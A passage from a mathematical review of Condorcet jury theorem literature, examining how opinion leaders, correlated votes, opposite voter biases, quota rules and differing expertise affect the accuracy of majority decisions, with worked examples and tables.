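The second theorem uses the probabilities closest to those of independent votes, measured by the sum of squared differences. Under this assumption, correlation does not change a simple majority's accuracy, which stays at 0.844 in the example. Positive correlation makes large majorities more common on both sides, but the gains and losses in accuracy cancel. A third method, which makes the votes as random as the competences and correlations allow, gives an accuracy of 0.804.

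A low average correlation is therefore weak evidence that a small group decides well. Competences and correlations estimated from voting records would not distinguish the group with an accuracy of 0.73 from the one with 0.91. Doing so would require knowing how often the majority was right, or why the votes are correlated.

### Following an opinion leader

The most widely used explanation of correlated votes in this literature is a shared opinion leader. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependent votes, and later authors credit it with the opinion-leader model. The leader does not vote. Each voter independently copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges correctly with probability p. In the original model, the leader's competence is also p. Karge credits *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann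 and Goodin, 2012) with letting the leader's competence differ from the voters' and finding the level of influence at which Condorcet's conclusion fails.

This threshold comes from considering separately what happens when the leader is right and when the leader is wrong. Once the leader has made a judgment, the votes are independent. If the leader is right, each vote is correct with probability π + (1 − π)p, which is above one half whenever p is. If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying, and does so with probability (1 − π)p. A large majority therefore overcomes the leader's mistake only if (1 − π)p is above one half, which means

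π < 1 − 1/(2p).

Below this threshold, a large electorate is almost always right. Above it, the electorate is right only when the leader is, so its accuracy approaches the leader's competence. The threshold does not depend on the leader's competence. It is 0.375 for voters with competence 0.8, about 0.167 for voters with competence 0.6, and about 0.09 for voters with competence 0.55.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) derives the covariance and correlation between votes from π. All the covariance comes from the leader, since the votes are independent once the leader's judgment is fixed. Each voter's probability of being right is higher by π when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. The covariance between any two votes is therefore π² times the variance of the leader's score, or π²q(1 − q), where q is the leader's competence. This holds whatever the voters' competences are.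 If they equal the leader's, the correlation is π².

Because the correlation between votes is the square of π, it can look small even when the leader's influence is harmful. If the voters and the leader all have competence 0.6 and π = 0.2, the correlation is only 0.04, but the majority's accuracy tends to 0.6 as the electorate grows. The following table uses the same competences.

| Probability of copying, π | Correlation | Ladha's bound, 101 voters | Majority accuracy, 101 voters | Limit for large electorates |
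|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.6 |

At π = 0.2, adding voters eventually makes the group less accurate. Accuracy peaks at about 0.75 with around forty voters, then falls to 0.64 with 1,001. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.48, so a small group may still reach the right answer by luck, but this becomes unlikely as the group grows.

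Arrhenius and Markström argue that their conclusions do not depend on exact independence, because accuracy changes continuously with the strength of the correlations. The change is continuous, but it can be very steep in a large electorate. With a million voters and competences of 0.6, raising π from 0.16 to 0.17 reduces accuracy from almost 1 to about 0.6, while the correlation rises only from 0.026 to 0.029.

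The second row of the table shows that Pivato's condition is sufficient but not necessary. At π = 0.1, average covariance stays at 0.0024 however large the electorate is, yet accuracy tends to 1 because the share of correct votes when the leader is wrong is 0.54, still a majority. Covariance has to vanish to guarantee this result only if nothing else is known about the pattern of votes.

Just above the threshold, no other pattern of votes with the same correlation could do appreciably more harm than a single leader. With competences of 0.6, the threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.028. At that correlation, Ladha's lower bound on the majority's chance of being right approaches exactly 0.6 as the group grows, and a large electorate just above the threshold does no better than that.

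Other sources of correlation can do less harm than an opinion leader. Pivato describes work by Berg and by Ladha that models the spread of opinions as draws from an urn. Suppose an urn holds six balls marked "right" and four marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with another of the same kind, so early votes influence later ones. Every voter's competence is 0.6, and the correlation between any two votes is 1/11, or about 0.09. As the group grows, majority accuracy approaches 0.746, compared with 0.6 if an opinion leader produced the same correlation.

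Having several leaders also helps, unless they all make the same mistakes. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, point out that leaders who always agree are equivalent to one leader, so they treat a single leader as the worst case. Suppose instead that three equal parts of a large electorate follow three independent leaders. With all competences at 0.6 and π at 0.2, the majority is wrong only when all three leaders are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, compared with 0.6 under one leader.

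How likely voters are to copy a leader may depend on how good the leader is. *Are good leaders truly good?* (Cato and Inoue, 2022) models rational voters who know how reliable the leader is. If the leader is more reliable than they are, they all follow the leader, and the electorate is only as accurate as the leader. If the leader is less reliable, they ignore the leader and Condorcet's theorem applies. A large electorate can therefore decide better with a less reliable leader.

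Cato and Inoue find the same reversal when voters copy only some of the time. Their voters have competence 0.55 and copy a leader with competence 0.8 one time in five, but a leader with competence 0.6 only one time in twenty. In a very large electorate, accuracy is 0.8 with the better leader and close to 1 with the worse one. Small electorates are still more accurate with the better leader, at about 0.79 compared with 0.70 for 25 voters, and the two accuracies are about equal at 100 voters.

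Another reason correlation is a poor measure of a leader's harm is that copying a leader who is always wrong creates no covariance, because the leader's vote has zero variance. If voters with competence 0.6 copy such a leader with probability 0.2, each votes correctly with probability 0.48. Their votes are still independent, but the majority in a large electorate is almost certainly wrong.

### Trading ability for independence

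In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in their diversity-trumps-ability theorem that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of individually more able ones. Thompson disputed the theorem in 2014. According to Karge, she criticised its mathematical rigour.

Pivato points out that this argument about solving problems is unrelated to the benefit of negatively correlated votes. Karge nevertheless applies the question to voting, asking how much independence from an opinion leader makes up for less ability. In this 2025 model, diversity again means a lower π. Voters may approve any number of the m options, one of which is correct, and the option with the most approvals wins. Ability is the margin, Δp, by which voters' average probability of approving the correct option exceeds their average probability of approving any wrong one when nobody influences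 them. With two options and one vote each, Δp is 2p − 1, so a competence of 0.75 corresponds to a margin of 0.5.

Karge relies on a lower bound that Karge and colleagues had proved the year before. For n voters and a leader with competence q, the probability that the correct option wins is at least

1 − (m − 1)·[q·exp(−½n·A²) + (1 − q)·exp(−½n·B²)],

where A = Δp(1 − π) and B = Δp(1 − π) − π.

Here A is the correct option's smallest expected lead over a wrong one, averaged per voter, when the leader is right, and B is the same quantity when the leader is wrong. Both assume the worst case, in which a right leader approves every option, cancelling the benefit of the leader's support, and a wrong leader approves every option except the correct one. The exponential terms come from another of Hoeffding's results, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its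 expected value.

The bound requires B to be positive, which means π must be below Δp/(1 + Δp). With two options, Δp is 2p − 1, so the threshold is (2p − 1)/(2p), which equals the earlier threshold of 1 − 1/(2p).

Karge then compares two groups of the same size. The more able group has margin Δp + λ and copies the leader with probability π. The more diverse group has margin Δp and copies with probability π − ε. Thus λ is the first group's advantage in ability, and ε is the second group's advantage in independence. According to Karge, the diverse group does better if

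ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δp).

Karge derives this condition by assuming a leader who is never right, which leaves only the term containing B. The diverse group's B exceeds the able group's by ε(1 + Δp) − λ(1 − π), and the condition requires this difference to be at least zero. When it is zero, the two bounds are equal. In Karge's example, Δp is 0.5, π is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, so the threshold for ε is about 0.053. A group that copies its leader slightly less than 15 percent of the time would then outperform one that copies 20 percent of the time but has a margin of 0.6.

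However, this compares the guarantees for two groups, and a better guarantee does not always mean greater accuracy. Suppose three voters in each group choose between two options and sometimes copy a leader whose competence is 0.75. Members of the able group have competence 0.8 and copy with probability 0.2, while members of the diverse group have competence 0.75 and copy with probability 0.14. The 0.06 difference in copying exceeds Karge's threshold, but the able group's accuracy is 0.875 and the diverse group's is only 0.839. Even without any copying, the diverse group would reach only 0.844. The threshold does not account for how copying helps when the leader is right.

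The gap between guaranteed and actual accuracy also affects Karge's reply to Barnett's objection that the binomial model cannot explain close elections. Karge takes 500,000 voters and a leader, all with competence 0.505, and sets π at 0.01. The formula gives 0.506, which Karge takes to match the intuition that such an election should be close. But calculating the accuracy of a simple majority directly gives about 0.74, because the majority is almost certainly right when the leader is right and still has a 0.47 probability of being right when the leader is wrong. The formula also does not strictly apply here, since a margin of 0.01 requires π to be below 0.0099. Even where it does apply, a low guaranteed accuracy is not evidence that the outcome is uncertain.

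Karge's threshold is more useful for large electorates in which both groups copy the leader little enough for the bound to apply. The majority in each group then errs almost only when the leader is wrong, which is the case the derivation considers. With two options, the condition requires voters in the diverse group to be at least as likely as those in the able group to vote correctly when the leader is wrong.

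Above the limit on π, small improvements in either independence or ability can have large effects. A very large electorate with competence 0.6 and π = 0.2 is no more accurate than its leader. Reducing π to 0.16 would make it almost always right, and so would raising the voters' own competence to 0.63 while keeping π at 0.2. But reducing π from 0.5 to 0.2 would make the electorate more diverse in Karge's sense without improving its decisions.

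## Voters with opposite biases

Two people's votes can be correlated even if neither influences the other and they follow no common leader. If both lean toward the same option, they tend to be right together when that option is correct and wrong together when it isn't. A majority made up of such people can be less accurate than any one of them. Adding people who lean the other way corrects this, but so does changing the number of votes an option needs to win, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to diversity.

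### Two competences for each voter

A voter's bias is the probability of voting correctly when a is right minus the probability of voting correctly when b is right. It is positive for a voter who leans toward a and negative for one who leans toward b. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a juror who believes strongly in human goodness and so recognises innocent defendants more reliably than guilty ones. They also describe a physician who relies on a test that over-diagnoses a condition, and so identifies most patients who have it but often misdiagnoses healthy ones.

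An X-voter is right with probability 0.9 when a is right and 0.3 when b is right. For a Y-voter, these probabilities are reversed. If a and b are equally likely to be right, both types have an overall competence of 0.6, and their biases are 0.6 and −0.6.

X-voters usually vote wrongly when b is right, but their votes still carry information. They vote for a with probability 0.9 when a is right and 0.7 when b is right, so a vote for a makes a slightly more likely to be right. A vote for b is stronger evidence, because X-voters cast it three times as often when b is right as when a is right. A biased voter's vote is informative whenever the voter's two conditional competences sum to more than 1.

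These figures could arise if each voter separately receives evidence that favours a, favours b or is unclear. The evidence favours the right option with probability 0.3, favours the wrong one with probability 0.1 and is unclear with probability 0.6. Everyone follows clear evidence. When the evidence is unclear, X-voters choose a, Y-voters choose b and a third type of voter tosses a coin. The third type is unbiased because its competence is 0.6 in both states. All three types have equally good evidence and differ only in how they vote when it is unclear.

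Once the state is fixed, the votes are independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. Averaged over both states, they are not. The law of total covariance divides the covariance between two votes, V₁ and V₂, into two parts:

Cov(V₁, V₂) = E[Cov(V₁, V₂ | state)] + Cov(c₁, c₂).

Here E stands for the average over the states, and c₁ and c₂ are the two voters' conditional competences, which change with the state. The first part is the average covariance within a state, which is zero for these voters. The second part comes from bias alone. Two X-voters are both 0.3 above their overall competence when a is right and both 0.3 below it when b is right, so their covariance is

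½ × 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09.

When an X-voter's chance of being right is above its average, a Y-voter's is below its own, and the covariance is −0.09. Dividing by the variance of 0.24 gives a correlation of 0.375 for two voters with the same bias and −0.375 for two with opposite biases. If the two states are equally likely, the covariance due to bias is always a quarter of the product of the two voters' biases.

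### From three voters to a large electorate

Three X-voters deciding by majority rule do slightly worse than one X-voter alone. Replacing one of the three with a Y-voter makes the committee better than three unbiased voters, although every voter in these committees has the same overall competence.

| Committee | Accuracy when a is right | Accuracy when b is right | Majority accuracy | Variance of correct votes |
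|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three X-voters | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.594 | 1.26 |
| Two X-voters, one Y-voter | 0.864 | 0.468 | 0.666 | 0.54 |
| Three unbiased voters | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.72 |

Pairing an X-voter with a Y-voter shows why the mixed committee does best. The third member's vote matters only when these two disagree. Whichever option is right, they are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. They disagree with probability 0.66, and the third member is then right with probability 0.6. The committee is therefore right with probability 0.27 + 0.66 × 0.6 = 0.666, whether the third member is an X-voter, a Y-voter or unbiased.

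Two unbiased voters are both wrong with probability 0.16, more than twice as often as an X and a Y. When an X and a Y both find the evidence unclear, their votes cancel and the third member decides. Two voters who toss coins agree half the time, and when they do, they outvote a colleague who may have clear evidence.

Two X-voters are worse still as a pair, because they disagree most often when b is right. The third X-voter has the casting vote with probability 0.42 when b is right but only 0.18 when a is right, and so decides mainly when X-voters judge badly.

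The same thing happens as an all-X group grows, because new members can change the result only when the existing members are one vote apart. Three X-voters split two to one with probability 0.63 when b is right and 0.27 when a is right, so adding two more X-voters does more harm than good.

| Group | 3 voters | 5 voters | 101 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All X-voters | 0.594 | 0.577 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
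| One more X-voter than Y-voters | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.995 | 1 |
| All unbiased | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.98 | 1 |

A very large all-X electorate always chooses a, so it is right only when a is right. Pivato's theorem does not cover this electorate, because X-voters are more likely to be wrong than right when b is right. An electorate with the same competences and correlation (0.375) but under an opinion leader does better, with an accuracy that tends to 0.6. Ben-Yashar (2014), in *The Generalized Homogeneity Assumption and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, examined groups of identical voters whose average competence is above one half and found that larger groups are less likely to decide correctly in most cases. The exceptions include voters who are better than chance in both states, since Condorcet's theorem then applies to each state separately.

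A mixed electorate can decide well without being evenly divided. If a share s of the voters are X-voters, the expected share of correct votes is 0.3 + 0.6s when a is right and 0.9 − 0.6s when b is right. Both exceed one half if s is between one third and two thirds, and accuracy then tends to 1 in each state by the theorem of Owen and colleagues on average competence. Outside that range, accuracy falls back toward 0.5. Convergence is slow near the edge of the range. With 101 voters, accuracy is about 0.93 if 60 of them are X-voters and about 0.67 if 70 are.

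### How much composition matters

Stone and Kagotani simulated committees with two types of member who had opposite biases. The mix of types mattered mainly when bias was high, but the best performance a committee could reach differed little between low and high bias. Their 2013 paper appeared in 2017 as *The Wisdom of the Multitude*, with the same findings.

The model requires each member to be at least minimally competent, meaning that an X-member must not be more likely to choose a when b is right than when a is right. According to *The Wisdom of the Multitude*, a 2015 article by Stone had already applied a general formula for the best voting rule to committees with equal and opposite biases, but the resulting expression "defies simple analysis", so simulation is a natural next step.

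For three voters under majority rule, however, the algebra is short. Let p be everyone's overall competence and d half the size of the bias, so that the conditional competences are p + d and p − d. Three voters with the same bias are less accurate than three unbiased voters by 3(2p − 1)d², while a mixed committee is more accurate than the unbiased voters by (2p − 1)d². Both differences are proportional to d², so halving the bias cuts the gap between the same-bias and mixed committees to a quarter. The next table keeps overall competence at 0.6.

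| X-voter's competence when a is right, when b is right | Three X-voters | Two X-voters, one Y-voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.642 | 0.650 |
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.624 | 0.656 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.666 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.552 | 0.680 |

The pattern matches the simulations. Composition makes a difference of less than 0.01 in the second row and almost 0.13 in the last, while the accuracy of the better committee barely changes across rows.

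In a large electorate, the share of X-voters must lie within (p − ½)/B of one half, where B is the size of the bias. If p is 0.6 and B is 0.8, the share must be between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. With the same p and a bias of 0.1, any share works, even 100 percent. How much bias counts as high therefore depends on competence, and when voters are only slightly better than chance, composition matters even if their bias is small.

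Strong bias can also make a larger committee less accurate. At the original figures of 0.9 and 0.3, two X-voters and one Y-voter reach an accuracy of 0.666. Adding two more X-voters lowers accuracy to 0.642 because the committee becomes less balanced. If one of the two added members is a Y-voter instead, accuracy rises to 0.713.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2016), in *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?*, proved a general ranking of such additions. They start from a group of equally competent, unbiased voters and add two people whose average competence is the same as everyone else's. Two newcomers with equal and opposite biases help most, followed by two unbiased ones, then two with the same bias. For example, if the group has three unbiased members with competence 0.6, its accuracy becomes 0.670 with two X-voters added, 0.683 with two unbiased voters, and 0.696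 with an X-voter and a Y-voter.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan explain the harm of a shared bias by diminishing returns. If both newcomers are better in one state and equally worse in the other, the group gains less accuracy in the first state than it loses in the second. They apply the result to medical tests, treating each test as a voter. Some gene-based cancer tests, and the PSA test for prostate cancer, are more reliable for patients who have the disease than for those who don't. On this model, a clinic that already combines several unbiased tests should prefer two more unbiased ones to two that are both biased toward finding cancer, if all of them are equally accurate on average.

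In either state, one member of a pair made up of an X and a Y votes correctly with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, so the pair contributes exactly as much as two unbiased voters with those competences. This is the gain from unequal competence that Kanazawa's theorem describes, but neither person is the better judge overall. That weakens the objection that the better members deserve the credit, although Arrhenius and Markström still regard such gains as the removal of a harm.

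### Likely states and costly errors

The case for balance weakens if one state is much more likely than the other. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan note that the best addition can then be people who are especially good in the more likely state. For the group of three unbiased voters above, adding two X-voters is better than adding an X and a Y once the probability that a is right exceeds about 0.56. This is partly because X-voters are then more competent overall than Y-voters.

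Unequal losses from the two errors have the same effect. *The Wisdom of the Multitude* judges a committee by its expected utility, which amounts to minimising

expected loss = α·L_a·(1 − C_a) + (1 − α)·L_b·(1 − C_b).

Here α is the prior probability that a is right, before anyone looks at the evidence. L_a is the loss from a wrong decision when a is right, and C_a is the committee's accuracy in that state. L_b and C_b are the corresponding figures for b. If the two losses are equal, the most accurate committee has the lowest expected loss.

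If a is acquittal and b is conviction, a jury of three X-voters convicts an innocent defendant with probability 0.028 and acquits a guilty one with probability 0.784. For a jury of two X-voters and a Y-voter, the probabilities are 0.136 and 0.532. If innocence and guilt are equally likely, the three X-voters are the better jury only if convicting an innocent person is more than 7/3 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Many people think it is, so for them the three X-voters are the better jury even under majority rule.

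The prior probability and the loss appear in the formula only as a product. A jury that considers both errors equally bad but faces innocent defendants 70 percent of the time would reach the same threshold of 7/3. When between one third and two thirds of a large electorate are X-voters, neither quantity matters much, because the majority is almost always right in both states.

An individual juror who wants to minimise expected loss votes according to the same product, the prior odds that the defendant is innocent multiplied by the loss from a wrongful conviction relative to that from a wrongful acquittal. The juror acquits on unclear evidence if this product is above 1. In the example, evidence of guilt is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so the juror convicts on it if the product is below 3. One juror may think innocence twice as likely as guilt and the two errors equally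 bad. Another may think innocence and guilt equally likely but a wrongful conviction twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The product is 2 for both, so they vote as X-voters and nobody could tell them apart by their votes.

*The Wisdom of the Multitude* credits Chwe (1999), in *Minority Voting Rights Can Maximize Majority Welfare*, with showing that a whole committee whose members have different prior beliefs is equivalent to one whose members share the same prior beliefs but have different attitudes to risk. But if the members' biases come from different beliefs about how many defendants are guilty, past cases might show whose beliefs are wrong, whereas members with different attitudes to the two errors disagree about what the committee should minimise, and none of them need be mistaken. Whether a bias of this second kind is a defect, and cancelling it an improvement, depends on whose losses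 the designer adopts.

### Changing the quota instead

Everything so far assumes that the option with more than half the votes wins. Under a quota rule, option a wins if it receives at least a fixed number of votes, and otherwise option b wins. Simple majority is the quota rule in which that number is just over half. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that among rules that treat all voters alike and never hurt an option for getting more votes, the best is a quota rule, though not necessarily simple majority.

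In a large all-X electorate, about 90 percent vote for a when a is right and about 70 percent when b is right. This difference is enough to identify the right option, but simple majority doesn't use it because both figures are above one half. If a needs more than 80 percent of the vote to win, the electorate is almost always right in both states. Even with only 101 X-voters, this rule raises accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.99.

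The expected vote shares for a in the two states differ by 20 percentage points whether the electorate is all-X, evenly mixed or unbiased. Mixing moves the two shares to 60 and 40 percent, so that they fall on either side of one half. In an all-X electorate, a higher quota would also put the threshold between the two shares, without changing them. This is a serious objection to crediting diversity with the improvement.

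The ideal line follows from the general theory of voting rules. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived the best rule for committees of a fixed size, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich express it using likelihood ratios. A vote for a by an X-voter multiplies the odds that a is right by 0.9/0.7, or 9/7. A vote for b divides them by 0.3/0.1, or 3. With equally likely states and equal losses, an all-X group should choose a if the odds end up above 1. Taking logarithms, this requires the share of votes for a to exceed

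ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln(9/7)) ≈ 0.814.

For Y-voters, the corresponding share is 0.186. In a mixed group, the ideal threshold is 0.814 times the number of X-voters plus 0.186 times the number of Y-voters. With equal numbers of each, the threshold is exactly half the votes, so simple majority suits that group. If an error when a is right becomes twice as serious, the threshold falls by about half a vote, whatever the size of the group.

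The best weights also show that biased voters are better sources of information here than an unbiased voter with the same overall competence. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich measure the quality of a voter's opinion by dividing the likelihood ratio of a vote for a by that of a vote for b, and the voter's weight is the logarithm of the result. X-voters and Y-voters both have a weight of 1.35, compared with 0.81 for the unbiased voter. An X-voter votes for b only on evidence for b, whereas any vote by the unbiased voter may be a coin toss that looks the same as an informed vote.

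A uniform committee can even beat a mixed one when each uses its best rule. If three X-voters choose a only when they are unanimous, they are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 when a is right and 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 when b is right, for an average accuracy of 0.693. Two X-voters and a Y-voter can do no better than 0.666, which they reach by majority rule.

With five members, the ranking changes. Four X-voters and one Y-voter do best, at 0.731, if a needs four votes to win. Three X-voters and two Y-voters reach 0.713, and five X-voters reach at most 0.711. These differences come mostly from rounding the ideal cutoff to a whole number of votes. For five X-voters the cutoff is 4.07, so a result of four votes for a is almost completely ambiguous. For four X-voters and one Y-voter it is 3.44, which separates three votes from four much more clearly. When the quota can vary, balanced committees have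 no general advantage.

The objection is stronger because opposite biases can cancel even when the voters on one side ignore the evidence. If someone who always votes for b replaces one of three X-voters, majority accuracy rises from 0.594 to 0.66, although the newcomer's overall competence is only 0.5. A Y-voter would raise it only slightly more. The committee now chooses a only if both X-voters do, so the change has the same effect as a stricter rule for choosing a. In a large electorate, accuracy would be close to 1 if 35 percent always voted for b and the rest were X-voters.

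Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give an example in which voters adopt such biases on purpose. Two members of a committee of three are each right with probability 2/3, and the third is always right. If all vote for the option they believe is correct, the majority is right with probability 8/9. If the first always votes for a and the second always votes for b, their votes cancel, the third member decides, and the committee is never wrong. If only one of them votes this way, accuracy falls to 5/6.

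### When mixing is still necessary

A special quota often cannot be used. In an election between two candidates, a rule requiring one of them to win 81 percent of the vote would be unacceptable, however well it corrected the voters' leanings. A standing committee may have to decide many questions under one fixed rule. If its members lean toward the cautious option each time, no single quota on "yes" votes will suit both proposals to approve a drug and proposals to withdraw one. A committee whose members have opposite biases needs no such adjustment under simple majority.

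The designer may also know too little about the voters' bias to choose a quota. If X-voters have conditional competences of 0.8 and 0.4, about 80 percent of them vote for a when a is right, so a quota of 80 percent would reject a about half the time that it is right. If the group consists of Y-voters, the same quota would never choose a, since at most 30 percent vote for it. An even mixture with simple majority works at either strength of bias, and the designer doesn't need to know which way any particular voter leans.

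In a very large group, the share of votes for option a would show which type of voter the group contained. With the original competences, a share of 90 or 70 percent would indicate X-voters, and 30 or 10 percent would indicate Y-voters. But few electorates would accept a rule that used this information, because option a would lose with 70 percent of the vote and win with 30 percent.

Choosing a balanced committee usually requires knowing people's biases too, but a lottery can partly replace this knowledge. If half of a large population are X-voters and half are Y-voters, a random committee of three includes both types with probability 3/4 and only one type with probability 1/4. Its accuracy is ¾ × 0.666 + ¼ × 0.594 = 0.648, exactly that of three unbiased voters. A lottery therefore removes the harm of bias on average, though it misses the further gain from deliberately balancing the committee.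 It helps much less if the whole population leans one way.

*Designing Committees for Mitigating Biases* examines both remedies for hiring committees whose members favour candidates similar to themselves. It first finds the voting rules that best reduce a given committee's biases, then considers how to choose the members. Name Correa and Yildirim (2020), in *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee*, show that these two choices can depend closely on each other. In their model, each expert can judge one aspect of a project and gives that aspect extra weight. The person appointing the experts has some preference for the status quo, and wants the least partisan experts if a project needs few votes to pass, the most partisan if it needs an intermediate number, and moderately partisan ones if it needs near-unanimity. Partisanship here means attachment to a specialty,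 so the ranking does not apply to X-voters and Y-voters.

Opposed members can also be valuable because of how they behave before the vote. In Chwe's model, the best procedure for the majority sometimes lets a minority enforce its favoured outcome even when outvoted. This power gives the minority a reason to participate meaningfully, and the majority benefits from the extra information. The group in this model needs an unusual voting rule to benefit from its members' opposing biases.

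*Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao 2019) studies committee members who all want their decision to match the true state of the world but differ in how much they lose from each type of error. They choose how much effort to put into gathering information before they vote. Under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. A designer who can choose both the members and the rule picks two types with opposing interests and requires unanimity. In this model, the committee's composition affects how much evidence its members collect. The quota objection takes that evidence as given, so it does not defeat this argument for mixing.

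## Separating the removal of bias from the gains of different competences

Arrhenius and Markström object that models of biased voters explain how a mixed committee reduces bias, but not what people with different backgrounds add. A committee can improve by no longer favoring one option, without gaining any new knowledge. The X-voters and Y-voters of the previous section, who are right with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.3 in the other, illustrate this. But voters who know different things can produce the same pattern of right and wrong votes, so we cannot distinguish the two benefits from correlations alone.

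### How much of the gain is bias removal

In an electorate of 101 voters with an overall competence of 0.6, majority accuracy is about 0.50 if all are X-voters, about 0.98 if all are unbiased, and about 0.995 if 51 are X-voters and 50 are Y-voters. Replacing the X-voters with equally competent unbiased voters removes the bias and raises accuracy by 0.48. The remaining gain of 0.015 comes from the spread of competence within each state, where about half of the mixed electorate has a competence of 0.9 and the rest 0.3. This spread lowers the variance of the number of correct votes within a state from about 24 to about 15.

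| Number of voters | Gain from removing bias | Gain from spread within each state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.031 |
| 101 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0 |

In large electorates, removing bias improves decisions more than combining different competences does. A uniformly biased group decides worse as it grows, while a large unbiased group is already right almost every time, so differences in competence can add little.

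When only two members change, the two effects are equally large. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's formulas show this for two people who join a group of equally competent, unbiased voters. With p for overall competence and d for half the bias, as before, two unbiased newcomers are both right with probability p². Averaged over the states, this probability is p² + d² for two newcomers with the same bias and p² − d² for two with opposite biases. The probability that both are wrong shifts by d² in the same direction. As in Feld and Grofman's result on unequal voters, a competent group loses accuracy when the two agree more often, so a shared bias lowers its accuracy by exactly as much as opposite biases raise it. For three unbiased voters with competence 0.6 and newcomers of type X or Y, the change is 0.013 in either direction.

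The split also depends on the choice of unbiased electorate. The unbiased voters above toss a coin when their evidence is unclear, which adds noise. If they abstained instead, their electorate's accuracy would exceed 0.999, slightly higher than that of the mixed electorate. We could also compare the mixed electorate with an unbiased one in which 51 voters have a competence of 0.9 in both states and 50 have a competence of 0.3. That electorate's accuracy is about 0.995 or slightly more, so by that standard the whole gain comes from removing bias. The higher quota from the previous section also suggests that the gain comes from removing bias, since it makes 101 X-voters almost as accurate as the mixed electorate.

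Arrhenius and Markström are right about this example, because all the voters have equally good evidence and mixing them only stops the majority from misusing it.

### Voters who know different things

Suppose a committee decides legal and engineering questions, which come up equally often. Lawyers vote correctly with probability 0.9 on legal questions and 0.5 on engineering questions, and engineers do the reverse. Generalists vote correctly with probability 0.7 on both. Everyone's overall competence is therefore 0.7, and nobody is biased toward either option.

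| Committee | Legal questions | Engineering questions | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lawyers | 0.972 | 0.5 | 0.736 |
| Two lawyers, one engineer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Three generalists | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.784 |

The algebra is the same as for biased voters, with the subject of the question replacing the state. Three lawyers do worse than three generalists by 3(2p − 1)d², and the mixed committee does better than the generalists by (2p − 1)d². With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, these differences are 0.048 and 0.016. *On the merit of non-specialization in the context of majority voting* (2020) concludes that majority voting works better when voters' skills do not depend on the state. This is true when three generalists are compared with three identical specialists, but not when they are compared with the mixed committee of specialists.

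If the members of a committee all leaned toward a, and each was right with probability 0.9 when a is right and 0.5 when b is right, the committee would have the same record as the lawyers. Two such voters have a correlation of 0.19, as do two lawyers. Two voters with opposite leanings have a correlation of −0.19, as do a lawyer and an engineer. Every possible pattern of right and wrong votes also has the same probability in both cases.

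To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what each question was about and which option each person chose. A lawyer makes five-sixths of their mistakes on engineering questions, and wrongly chooses a as often as b. The leaning voters make five-sixths of their mistakes by choosing a, whatever the subject.

Changing the voting rule also helps separate the two effects, because a different rule can correct a bias that the designer knows about but cannot supply knowledge that the voters lack. In a group of 101 people who lean toward a, about 90 percent vote for a when it is right and 50 percent when it is wrong, so a quota of around 75 percent for a makes the group almost infallible. No quota does this for 101 lawyers, because their votes on engineering questions are no better than coin tosses. Under any rule, their overall accuracy cannot exceed 0.75 unless people who know engineering join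 the group.

Under simple majority, a larger uniform group can replace a diverse one as long as competence in the worse circumstance, whether a state or a subject, is above one half. The table keeps competence at 0.9 in the better circumstance and varies it in the worse one.

| Competence in the worse circumstance | Three alike | Two of one type, one of the other | 101 alike | 51 of one type, 50 of the other |
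|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.80 | 0.75 | almost 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.666 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

In the first row, seven voters of the same type reach 0.854, just short of the mixed committee of three, and nine reach 0.866. Diversity here saves six people's time, but adding more voters of the same type would work as well. In the second row, no uniform group of any size matches the mixed committee of three, and in the third, enlarging a uniform group makes it worse.

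Whether competence is above or below one half does not correspond exactly to whether a voter lacks knowledge or is biased. A voter with competences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the two states is biased, but the bias is harmless in a large group of such voters because both competences exceed one half. Ignorance alone can lower competence only to one half, because a person who knows nothing can toss a coin. Competence falls below one half only when something draws the voter toward the wrong answer, such as a leaning or misleading evidence.

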